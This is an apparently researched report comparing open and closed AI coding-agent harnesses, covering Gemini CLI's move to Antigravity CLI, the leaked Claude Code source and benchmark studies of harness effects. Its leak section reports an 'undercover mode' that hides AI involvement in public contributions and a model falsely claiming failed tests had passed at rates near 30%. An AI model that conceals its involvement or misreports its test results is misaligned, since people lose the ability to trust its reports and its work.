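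Of the 30 agents that qualified, 12 (including Claude Code) were chat applications with tools, 13 were platforms for automating business tasks, and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen.

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, on subjects from the company's legal home to the agent's memory and safety testing. Seven of them each took a group of fields, so that the same person answered the same question for every product, and at least one other person reviewed each answer. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations but ran no experiments on the agents. They found no information for 227 fields, about one in six.

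They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any way, and four companies offered substantive comments. Most entries therefore record what an outsider could find, which makes them more reliable for counting what is public than for describing what the companies do.

Under "component accessibility", the AI Agent Index's entry for *Codex* lists the harness as open source and the models as closed. It does not separate the command-line program from the editor extension or the web product. The release date it gives, May 16, 2025, probably refers to the cloud version, as OpenAI had published the code for the command-line program a month earlier.

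The figure of seven open agents covers developers that opened "their agent framework or harness", but a company can publish a framework while keeping the harness in its own product closed. The figure also includes n8n, which is only source-available, so at most six of the 30 would count as open source.

The selection criteria probably also lower the share of open products. Staufer and colleagues left out development frameworks, many of which are open source, and agents that only write code. They also favoured products from large companies. Their count shows that most prominent, finished, general-purpose agents were closed at the end of 2025, but not that most agent software was.

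OpenAI and Google each had both open and closed agent products. OpenAI had opened the Codex harness but not ChatGPT's agent or AgentKit, its tool for building business agents. Google had opened Gemini CLI but not Gemini Enterprise. Both open products were coding tools that run on a programmer's own machine.

### How Google replaced Gemini CLI

Less than five months after the survey's cutoff, Google announced that it would move most individual users of Gemini CLI to a closed product. Google had released Gemini CLI in June 2025, and its launch post, *Gemini CLI*, called it "an open-source AI agent" for the terminal. It had the same Apache 2.0 licence as Codex. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) noted that companies including Figma, Shopify and Stripe had connected their software to it.

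Google announced the change on May 19, 2026, during its I/O developer conference. In Google's post, *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) said that Gemini CLI had attracted millions of users, more than 100,000 GitHub stars, hundreds of contributors and 6,000 merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the project. They did not say how many of the 6,000 came from outside Google. The company's own engineers also worked on the project, so the figure should not be read as a count of volunteer contributions.

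From June 18, 2026, Google's servers would reject Gemini CLI requests from users with a free individual account or a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription. Those users would have to switch to Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI would still work for organizations with a Standard or Enterprise licence for Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant for businesses, and for anyone who pays per use through an API key, a code that lets a program call the model.

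The change cut off paying subscribers to Pro and Ultra, although FOSS Force wrote that it affected only "open source users" and spared people who pay. Access through an API key was broader than Google's post suggested. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, fact-checked on October 15, 2026, found that the program still worked with a free key, although a single task used up the day's allowance for one of the models.

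Lyalin and Mullen explained the decision by saying that developers now wanted several agents that could divide up a task and communicate with each other. They argued that this required the terminal program to share a "unified backend" with Google's other tools. Antigravity CLI uses the same harness as the Antigravity desktop app, so an improvement to one reaches the other. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) also described the change as folding one tool into a larger platform.

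This is a reasonable argument for having one harness, but not for closing it. The Codex products also share one harness, and it is open. Google's post did not mention that the new program had a different licence, or explain why.

*Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that Antigravity CLI's public repository contained a changelog, a readme file and an animated image of the program. Some users accused Google of using open-source contributions to improve a closed product, which the Apache licence permits anyone to do. It is unclear how much code Google reused. Wholesale copying is unlikely because Antigravity CLI is written in Go and Gemini CLI in TypeScript, but Google did carry over features such as hooks, subagents and extensions.

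Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, raised more practical objections. Antigravity CLI did not support the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that editors such as Zed use to connect to agents, and Google offered no tool for transferring settings from Gemini CLI. Google seems to have added at least the protocol support since then. By November 2026, *Antigravity CLI* (2026), an entry in the software directory Terminal Trove, described the program as using the protocol to connect to editors.

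With no source code to read, a programmer called mccoyb had a few AI agents examine the 140-megabyte program file. mccoyb listed their findings in *Gemini CLI will stop working from June 18, 2026*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user primaprashant. The agents found software for controlling a browser, a sandbox for Macs, a crash reporter, a system for switching features on and off, and support for skills and subagents. By mccoyb's account, this was more than the documentation or the repository revealed. Such a list shows which components are present, but not the rules by which the harness chooses between them or whether all of them are in use.

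Publishing the client's source might not restore everything that users could read before. Lyalin and Mullen described the new platform as including "a powerful server-side harness" but did not say which decisions the server makes and which remain on the user's machine. If the server decides how to divide a task among agents, for example, the client's code would show the client receiving instructions but not how the server produced them. Gemini CLI's public code, by contrast, includes the agent loop.

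The old code is still public. Lyalin told users on GitHub that the repository would stay available under Apache 2.0, and that Google would keep updating it with new models and security fixes for its business customers. Brethof AI found in October that Google was still publishing weekly releases. Anyone can copy the project and develop it on their own, but the licence did not guarantee access to the model. Gemini CLI works only with Gemini models, and Google decides which accounts its servers will accept, so anyone running a copy would have needed either an API key or to change the code to use another company's model.

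Antigravity CLI was still closed source in late 2026. Brethof AI described it as closed in October, and Terminal Trove listed it as proprietary in an entry last updated on November 18. One participant in the Hacker News discussion had relayed a Google employee's remark that the company might open the source, but six months later there was no sign that it had.

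## What did the exposure of Claude Code's source reveal?

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published readable source code for the Claude Code client. Researchers and journalists have since described the code. From their accounts, readers can compare a closed harness with its own documentation and with open harnesses to see what a company withholds by keeping its harness closed.

### How the code became public

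Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Each release was supposed to contain only minified code, but version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that helps programmers trace errors in minified code. A source map matches positions in the minified file to lines in the original, and can also include the original files' text. Companies normally keep the source maps of closed software private because anyone who has one may be able to reverse the minification.

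The 59.8-megabyte source map let people rebuild about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's original TypeScript, in roughly 1,900 files. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time and linked to a copy of the code.

Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Engineer's Codex reports in *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, blamed a developer's mistake, not a fault in the company's tools. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) reports that a security researcher thought someone had probably taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. Nolan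 also reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic then sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to take down infringing material. The notice listed one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, or linked copies, Ars Technica reported. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had also alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

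Many of the 8,100 repositories taken down contained no leaked code and were forks of Anthropic's official public repository, which holds the plugins. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Cherny said the wider takedown was unintentional, and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake". Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 forks listed in the notice, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

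Rewritten versions stayed online. A developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to port Claude Code to Python, and the result, Claw Code, soon had more than 75,000 GitHub stars. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Its supporters call it a clean-room rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. The newsletter Engineer's Codex describes one developer who copied the repository and had an AI port it, which does not fit that definition well. No court had ruled on this kind of AI rewrite when the newsletter covered the case.

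### What the code added to the documentation

Anthropic publishes user manuals for Claude Code but no detailed account of its architecture. Liu, Zhao and colleagues set out to write one in *Dive into Claude Code* (2026), using the source of version 2.1.88. They found that the agent loop is simple and that most of the code supports it. They cite a community estimate that only 1.6% of the code concerns the AI's decisions. The figure depends on how whoever made the estimate sorted the files, so it is best read as a sign that the share is small.

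Much of the supporting code manages context. The manual explains that Claude Code summarizes a conversation when space runs short. The source showed how it tries to delay summarizing and what it does afterwards. Liu and colleagues count five methods of reducing context that run before every model call, including one that shortens overlong individual tool results. Before summarizing, the harness removes images from the conversation. After the model writes the summary, the harness adds up to five files back to the context, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026).

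Claude Code stores its long-term memory in three layers. The first is a short index, always in the model's context, that lists where to find information. The second is the information itself, kept in separate files that the harness loads when the model needs them. The third is old transcripts, which the agent can search for particular words but never loads whole. The instructions also tell the model to treat its memories as hints and check them against the code.

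Anthropic had already documented the order of the permission rules, but the source showed how those rules work with the other checks. Liu and colleagues describe seven permission modes and several independent safeguards, any one of which can block an action. VentureBeat reported that more than 2,500 lines of code check shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues found that a background subagent cannot ask the user questions, so the harness refuses any action that would require asking.

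The source also contained a "coordinator mode", in which one agent plans the work and others carry it out. The workers can use only 16 of Claude Code's 43 tools. The coordinator takes the job through research, synthesis, implementation and then verification. Some subagents start with an exact copy of the parent agent's prompt, so that Anthropic's servers can reuse their earlier processing of it. Engineer's Codex wrote that five such agents cost "barely more than 1", but gave no measurements.

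Some features were complete or partly built but switched off in the public version. Engineer's Codex counted 44 hidden feature flags, the settings that turn such features on and off. The feature that attracted the most attention was Kairos, an agent that would run continuously in the background and decide for itself when to act. It could send notifications to the user's phone and follow changes to a project on GitHub. While the user was away, a process called autoDream would merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions. The flags don't show whether or when Anthropic meant to release any of these features.

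Other instructions applied when Anthropic's staff used the agent on public software projects. In this "undercover mode", Claude Code must not mention internal code names or identify itself when describing its changes. VentureBeat called these "stealth" contributions. Engineer's Codex thought the main purpose was to stop code names from leaking, but pointed out that Anthropic employees were also contributing to open-source projects without disclosing that an AI had helped write the code.

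The source also showed that Claude Code sometimes gave the model different instructions for Anthropic's employees than for its customers. Barbaste and colleagues found that internal builds set word limits on the model's messages as an experiment, while customer builds had only a general instruction to be brief. A rule against claiming that tests had passed when they had failed also went to internal builds first. That rule may have been a response to false claims by an unreleased model. According to VentureBeat, comments in the code listed a false-claims rate of 29% to 30% for a recent version of the model, compared with 16.7% for an earlier one. The press accounts do not explain how Anthropic measured those rates.

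### What was missing

The package contained the client. It did not include the weights of the Claude models, as Nolan noted, or their training data. It also left out the software on Anthropic's servers, so it could not show how those servers handle a request.

Engineer's Codex describes two features that are meant to hinder competitors who record Claude Code's traffic and use it to train their own models. In the first, the client sends a setting that adds descriptions of fake tools to the prompt. In the second, the server replaces some of the model's text with signed summaries. Readers of the source could learn that the second feature existed, but the package did not include the code that writes the summaries.

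The exposed source did not include even the whole client. Claude Code can mark its requests to show that they come from a genuine copy of the program, but the TypeScript contained only a placeholder for this mark. A separate compiled component filled in the real value.

The exposed code also describes a single version. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206 by July 2026 and has since changed the default permission mode.

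### Claude Code compared with ten other harnesses

In a July 2026 study, Barbaste and colleagues compared the source of eleven coding harnesses. Ten have public source code: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands, OpenCode, Pi, Hermes, OpenClaw, Aider, Mistral Vibe (from the French AI company Mistral) and Mini-SWE-agent (a deliberately small agent for research). For Claude Code, they used a copy of the March source circulating online.

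The study recorded the exact version of each program and examined seven subsystems in each. It also searched the code and the lists of outside libraries for particular technologies, such as agent frameworks. For eight of the systems, copies from April showed what had changed by July in those that had released new source. The study did not run the programs on a common set of tasks, so it is good evidence of how the harnesses are built, but not of how well they work. Some of its comparisons, such as calling Claude Code's permission system the most "elegant", are matters of judgement.

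The programs range from about 5,000 lines of code for Mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines, to 1.1 million for Codex. Claude Code and OpenCode each have around half a million. Size is a poor guide to the complexity of the agent itself, because a large codebase may include several user interfaces. OpenCode's terminal, web and desktop clients and its developer kit make up about three-fifths of its code, not counting tests.

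| Subsystem | Claude Code, March 2026 | The other ten, mostly July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Runs read-only tools in parallel and edits in sequence | Eight use the same basic loop |
| Model integration | Keeps the fixed part of the prompt separate so that servers can reuse it | Five also arrange prompts or requests for reuse |
| Tools | 43, many described to the model only when needed | From one in Mini-SWE-agent to at least 109 in OpenClaw |
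| Memory and context | Summarizes the conversation near the limit | Six do the same |
| Safety and permissions | Hooks, a classifier and questions to the user, with an optional sandbox | Codex has similar checks and its own sandbox; Pi has no sandbox by default |
| Orchestration | Subagents can start further subagents | Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw also allow this; Aider and Mini-SWE-agent have no subagents |
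| Extensibility | Hooks, skills, plugins and MCP | Eight support skills and seven support MCP |

Claude Code resembles the open systems in most of its basic design. None of the eleven systems builds its agent loop on a general framework such as LangGraph or searches code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Claude Code uses ordinary text search instead.

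The projects differ mostly in how far each has developed particular parts. Barbaste and colleagues judged Claude Code's subagent system the most sophisticated of the group, but Claude Code could not automatically detect when an agent was stuck repeating itself, whereas OpenHands checks for five patterns of repetition. More work had gone into Codex's sandbox.

Some differences narrowed between April and July. In April, only Claude Code used a language model to review risky actions before they ran, but by July Codex had a similar reviewer. Codex had also adopted Claude Code's hook names, and OpenHands could read its plugin format. Competitors could have learned about the hooks and plugins from Anthropic's developer documentation rather than from the leak.

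The origin of internal designs is harder to trace. OpenHands, for instance, splits its prompt into fixed and changing parts, as Claude Code does. Barbaste and colleagues say in one passage that OpenHands arrived at this design independently, and in another that it adopted the design from Claude Code. Their comparison can show that two programs are alike, but it can't always show why.

### Few secrets or valuable engineering?

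One view is that the closed code held few secrets. Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, called the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental" because it exposed the harness and not the model, Live in the Future reported. Much of the system prompt had always been readable in the npm package, according to Engineer's Codex. Anthropic had also explained some of its design choices publicly. For example, it had reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, which helps explain why it wanted a classifier to review actions instead.

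The AI Agent Index offers some support for this view. Staufer and colleagues chose Claude Code as their sample entry because its documentation was good enough to fill in every field. But a completed field may contain little detail. For example, the Index accurately describes Claude Code's memory as "Hierarchical md memory", meaning text files arranged in levels, but a developer could not rebuild the three-layer system from that description.

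VentureBeat took the opposite view and called the code "a literal blueprint" that would let competitors build similar agents for a fraction of the research budget, though it didn't estimate the saving. Competitors could already study Codex, a full commercial harness that had been public for nearly a year. The leak gave them a second example, which solved some of the same problems differently.

The first view is more convincing about the overall design, because open projects use the same kind of loop, the same way of shortening conversations and many of the same extension formats. The second is more convincing about the details. Choosing when to summarize, which files to restore and when a background agent should give up takes testing and experience with real users, and a small company could save time by starting from Anthropic's choices. Not all of the code was worth copying, however. Engineer's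 Codex found a 3,167-line function, which would be difficult to maintain.

The least public material concerned Kairos, the unreleased models and their false-claims rates, rather than how the harness worked. Competitors could not have learned these details by studying an open harness. A company could leave them out when publishing its harness, so Anthropic would probably give away less by opening Claude Code deliberately than it did through the leak.

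### Should researchers use the leaked code?

Liu and colleagues analysed the leaked code directly. They state that all their material came from "publicly available online sources", that they used nothing unauthorized, and that the rights to the code belong to Anthropic. Their claim to have used nothing unauthorized is doubtful. Although the code could be downloaded, Anthropic had not given permission to publish it and had been trying to remove copies for two weeks when the paper appeared.

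Barbaste and colleagues also used the code, but treated it mainly as a problem of method. They call Claude Code "the weakest link on reproducibility" in their study because researchers can get the ten other programs from official repositories but have no official source for this one. They suggest testing their findings against the public Claude Agent SDK and the behaviour of the current program. This would work for some claims but would not confirm those about the program's internals, since the SDK contains no source code for the agent loop and the program has changed since March.

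Other researchers did not use the leaked code. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies 13 open-source coding agents and excludes Claude Code because Anthropic has not published its source. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how changes to a harness affect an agent's quality, examines Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenHands. Both could answer general questions about harnesses without leaked material, but their conclusions may not apply to Claude Code, one of the most widely used agents.

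A middle course is to cite what others have reported about the code. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, uses press accounts of the leak to show how large a commercial agent can become, but not to estimate how much of Claude Code an AI wrote, because nobody has audited that. Citing reports avoids handling the code but means relying on journalists and bloggers who worked quickly. They disagreed on basic facts such as the code's size, which Engineer's Codex put at 600,000 lines, and the release date, which *Inside Claude Code* gave as March 30.

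Open-source programs are the better choice for most research on harnesses, because anyone can check the results and there are now enough mature projects to make useful comparisons. The case for using the leaked code is strongest when a question is specifically about Claude Code, matters to the public and can't be answered from other sources. Whether the product hides its involvement in public software projects meets these conditions, though how it arranges its memory files probably doesn't.

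Researchers who use the code should name the version, explain how they obtained it and describe their findings in their own words. Copyright generally protects a program's text but not the methods behind it, so a description carries less legal risk than an excerpt. Downloading the code may itself make an unauthorized copy, however. Researchers should also report any security flaw to Anthropic before publishing it, since VentureBeat warned that attackers could use the source to design projects that trick Claude Code into running harmful commands.

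## How much does the harness change an agent's results?

Researchers can measure the effect of a harness by running one model on the same tasks in two harnesses. In published results, the difference ranges from unmeasurable to a score at least three times as high. When both harnesses are complete and work properly, the gap is usually a few percentage points, and often no larger than the gap between two runs of the same harness. Larger gaps tend to appear when one harness discards information, runs out of room for the conversation, or has tools and instructions that do not suit the model.

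The harness's effect on results matters most for closed products. If Claude models worked far better in Claude Code than in any open harness, outsiders could not reproduce the product's results without its code.

### One model, two opposite results

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs the software it needs, runs it and answers questions about the output. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models on several benchmarks, first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a harness the team had built to make swapping models easy. Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a version that used Claude Code, and the score rose to 78%, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December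 2025.

The score later rose from 78% to 95% because of changes to the grading, not the harness. Carlini had also found grading mistakes, such as rejecting correct answers over tiny rounding differences. The HAL team checked the work by hand, accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks, and removed a task that relied on data no longer available online. The harness effect is therefore the 36 points between 42% and 78%, which both come from the old grading. Comparing 42% with 95% would include the effect of the grading changes. The leaderboard gives no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run, which the same mistakes may have lowered.

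Claude Code did not help every model:

| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each of these scores. The benchmark had 45 tasks, so CORE-Agent's lead with Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could be due to chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

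METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 4.5 on different tasks in February 2026 and found no advantage for Claude Code. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result. Before each action, Triframe also has one subagent give advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. A METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

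The researcher used bootstrap samples to check whether chance could explain the differences. Each sample is a simulated repeat of the experiment, made by drawing at random from the real results until the set is the same size as the original. Some results appear several times and others not at all. Recalculating the score for many such samples shows how much it depends on which results happened to be in the test.

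Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to even. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages indicate how confident one can be about which harness is better, not the harnesses' success rates or the size of the difference between them.

METR's test was also limited because it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI had adapted for Codex. The researcher described the code connecting the two products to METR's tests as rough, and thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the products' results.

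Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent in the HAL test, but did not do measurably better with Claude Code than with ReAct in METR's. The two tests also used different tasks. The HAL result shows that CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5 badly, but not that Claude Code is better than simple harnesses in general, since ReAct is even simpler than CORE-Agent and did as well as Claude Code on METR's tasks.

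### Vendor SDKs against a neutral harness

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common assumption that a model solves more tasks in its own company's harness than in a neutral one. The neutral harness was deepagents, which is built on LangGraph and works with models from many companies. Arjmandi compared it with the Claude Agent SDK, using Opus 4.8 in both, and with the Codex SDK, using GPT-5.5 in both.

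The main test had 80 programming tasks, and each harness attempted every task twice. Sixty-one were repository tasks, which required changes to one of three private codebases belonging to Arjmandi's company. The other 19 came from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Each run had its own virtual machine, and hidden tests checked whether the agent's code worked.

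On average, the choice of harness made little difference in the study. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's SDK and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of -1.25 points for the vendor's harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's SDK and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from -10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from -4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. A very large average advantage in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

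The small average for Opus 4.8 conceals two larger differences:

| Tasks | Runs per harness | Passed in Claude Agent SDK | Passed in deepagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 122 | 46 (37.7%) | 57 (46.7%) | -9.0 points |
| 19 contest tasks | 38 | 32 (84.2%) | 23 (60.5%) | +23.7 points |
| All 80 tasks | 160 | 78 (48.8%) | 80 (50.0%) | -1.25 points |

Anthropic's SDK passed 11 fewer runs on the 61 repository tasks (9.0 percentage points lower) and nine more on the 19 contest tasks (23.7 points higher). Overall, it passed two fewer runs out of 160, a difference of 1.25 points. It would have come out ahead if contest tasks had made up a larger share of the set.

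Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. Randomly shuffling the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks produced a contrast this large only about 0.3% of the time. But the tasks could have been divided in other ways, and 19 tasks is a small sample. GPT-5.5 did not show the pattern. It solved every contest task in both harnesses, and its results on repository tasks differed by only 1.6 points between them.

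The averages also depend on which tasks were chosen. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's SDK had disagreed in an earlier round. These tasks made up 30% of the main test but 9% of the full collection of 256.

The harnesses differed more clearly in how often they finished on time. Arjmandi stopped any run still going after 20 minutes and tested the code it had written by then. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of its 160 runs and Anthropic's SDK in one. Eleven of the 32 stopped runs had already produced working code, so they counted as successes. The success rate does not capture this difference, but a person waiting for the agent to finish would notice it.

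Arjmandi tested the SDKs rather than the finished products. Both SDKs run the same harness as the corresponding product, but Arjmandi turned off their approval and sandbox features and ran the agents without human guidance. The results may not apply to someone using Claude Code or Codex interactively.

### Comparisons with the models of late 2026

Most early comparisons used only one run of each model in each harness, but an agent rarely gets exactly the same score twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. In their own study, Liu and Han repeated runs to compare the effect of a new harness with the effect of simply trying again.

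Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command shell and little else. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. They cut off internet access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early runs.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks, the size of CORE-Bench, would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time.

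Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, did about equally well in all three harnesses. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the remaining tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opus 5.5 solved so many of these tasks that a better harness had little room to improve the score.

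Even large changes to Claude Code had little effect. When Liu and Han removed its file-editing tools, removed its command shell, or used a version from a year earlier, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the hardest tasks. This suggests that the closed details of Claude Code contribute little to its success on this kind of test, although they may matter for other work.

Some models' scores did depend on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. A likely reason is that OpenCode stopped when a response reached the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

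Other kinds of work also show no general advantage for a company's own harness. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, asked agents to turn a single photograph of a room into a working 3D simulation with doors and drawers that open. They scored the simulations out of 100 for accuracy and tested three models in several harnesses on 30 of the tasks:

| Model | Its company's harness | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
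|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 (Codex) | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 (DSH) | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 (ZCode) | 18.0 | 22.4 |

None of the three models did best in its own company's harness. But the differences between harnesses are small, and with this number of tasks, chance may have played a part. For GPT-6 Astra, they are also smaller than the effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Raising it from "high" to the maximum increased Astra's score in Codex from 39.7 to 48.9.

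*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few recent results that appear to favour a vendor's harness. It gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip with current information from the web. GPT-5.6 Luna satisfactorily completed 32.5% of them in Codex at high reasoning effort, compared with 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code, all at medium effort. The difference in effort may explain some of Codex's lead, though Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness "matters substantially".

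In their results, GPT-6 Sol completed 28.6% of tasks in Codex at medium effort and 39.0% at high effort. That 10-point increase is as large as Codex's lead over Goose with GPT-5.6 Luna. At medium effort, GPT-6 Sol did slightly better in Qwen Code (32.5%) than in Codex. Effort might account for much of Codex's apparent advantage, though Qwen Code's 13.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna is low enough that the harness probably contributed as well.

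### Which parts of a harness matter?

Comparing two complete harnesses cannot show which part caused a difference in results. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead built one harness and varied its context management, planning and tools. They tested four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

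For each combination of model and benchmark, the study tested five methods of managing context (including no management), each with four context window sizes. It also tested one version without planning and one that gave the model a command shell instead of separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. That makes 22 settings for each of the eight combinations, or 176 in total.

Context management helped most when the context window was small. It raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 points at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Without context management, an agent had to stop when the window was full, which happened in 79% of runs with the smallest window and 9% with the largest. More elaborate methods added little. For example, Fan and colleagues gave models a tool to recover text that the harness had removed,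 but the models hardly ever called it.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar result with an even smaller context window of 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to signs that the agent was stuck, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Arjmandi notes that the same change made almost no difference in a wide window.

Planning and tools had different effects on weak and strong models. Fan and colleagues measured these success rates on SWE-bench Verified with the largest window:

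| Model | Full harness | Without planning | With a shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The planning component keeps a written list of steps in the model's context. Without it, the smallest Nemotron model often stopped before editing any code. The largest Nemotron and Mistral models solved about as many tasks with or without it, but planning cut their costs by around 30% because they rechecked finished work less.

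The largest Nemotron did slightly better with only a shell, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. With only a shell, Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained almost 7 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work involves shell commands. The best set of tools can therefore depend on the task, even for the same model.

All four models were weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those. The shell-only version also removed some automatic checks on edited files, so it differed in more than the number of tools.

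Extra components can still help fairly strong models with large projects. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added components one at a time to a small harness and tested it on ProgramBench, in which agents write whole software repositories. Structured tools raised the score by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subagents for particular jobs raised it by 5.9 and 4.5 points.

### When a harness discards the model's reasoning

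Some of the largest harness effects appear on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, so it needs to remember what it has learned. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested models in a simple harness so that it could compare them on equal terms.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's version, which changed two settings. OpenAI's version kept the model's private reasoning, which the official harness deleted after every action. It also used compaction, whereas the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With these changes, the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

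OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score. The Decoder reported that the change put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

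ARC Prize then measured a similar effect itself on games that it does not publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning and used compaction, though at different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At the low level, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. More reasoning effort made up for some, but not all, of what the standard harness discarded.

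Bonamy and Choi cite the GPT-5.6 Sol result as evidence that harness design matters. OpenAI offers both settings to any developer who uses its API, and an open-source harness can turn them on, so the result doesn't show that a company needs a secret harness to get good results. The compaction does, however, run on OpenAI's closed servers.

### Equal scores at different costs

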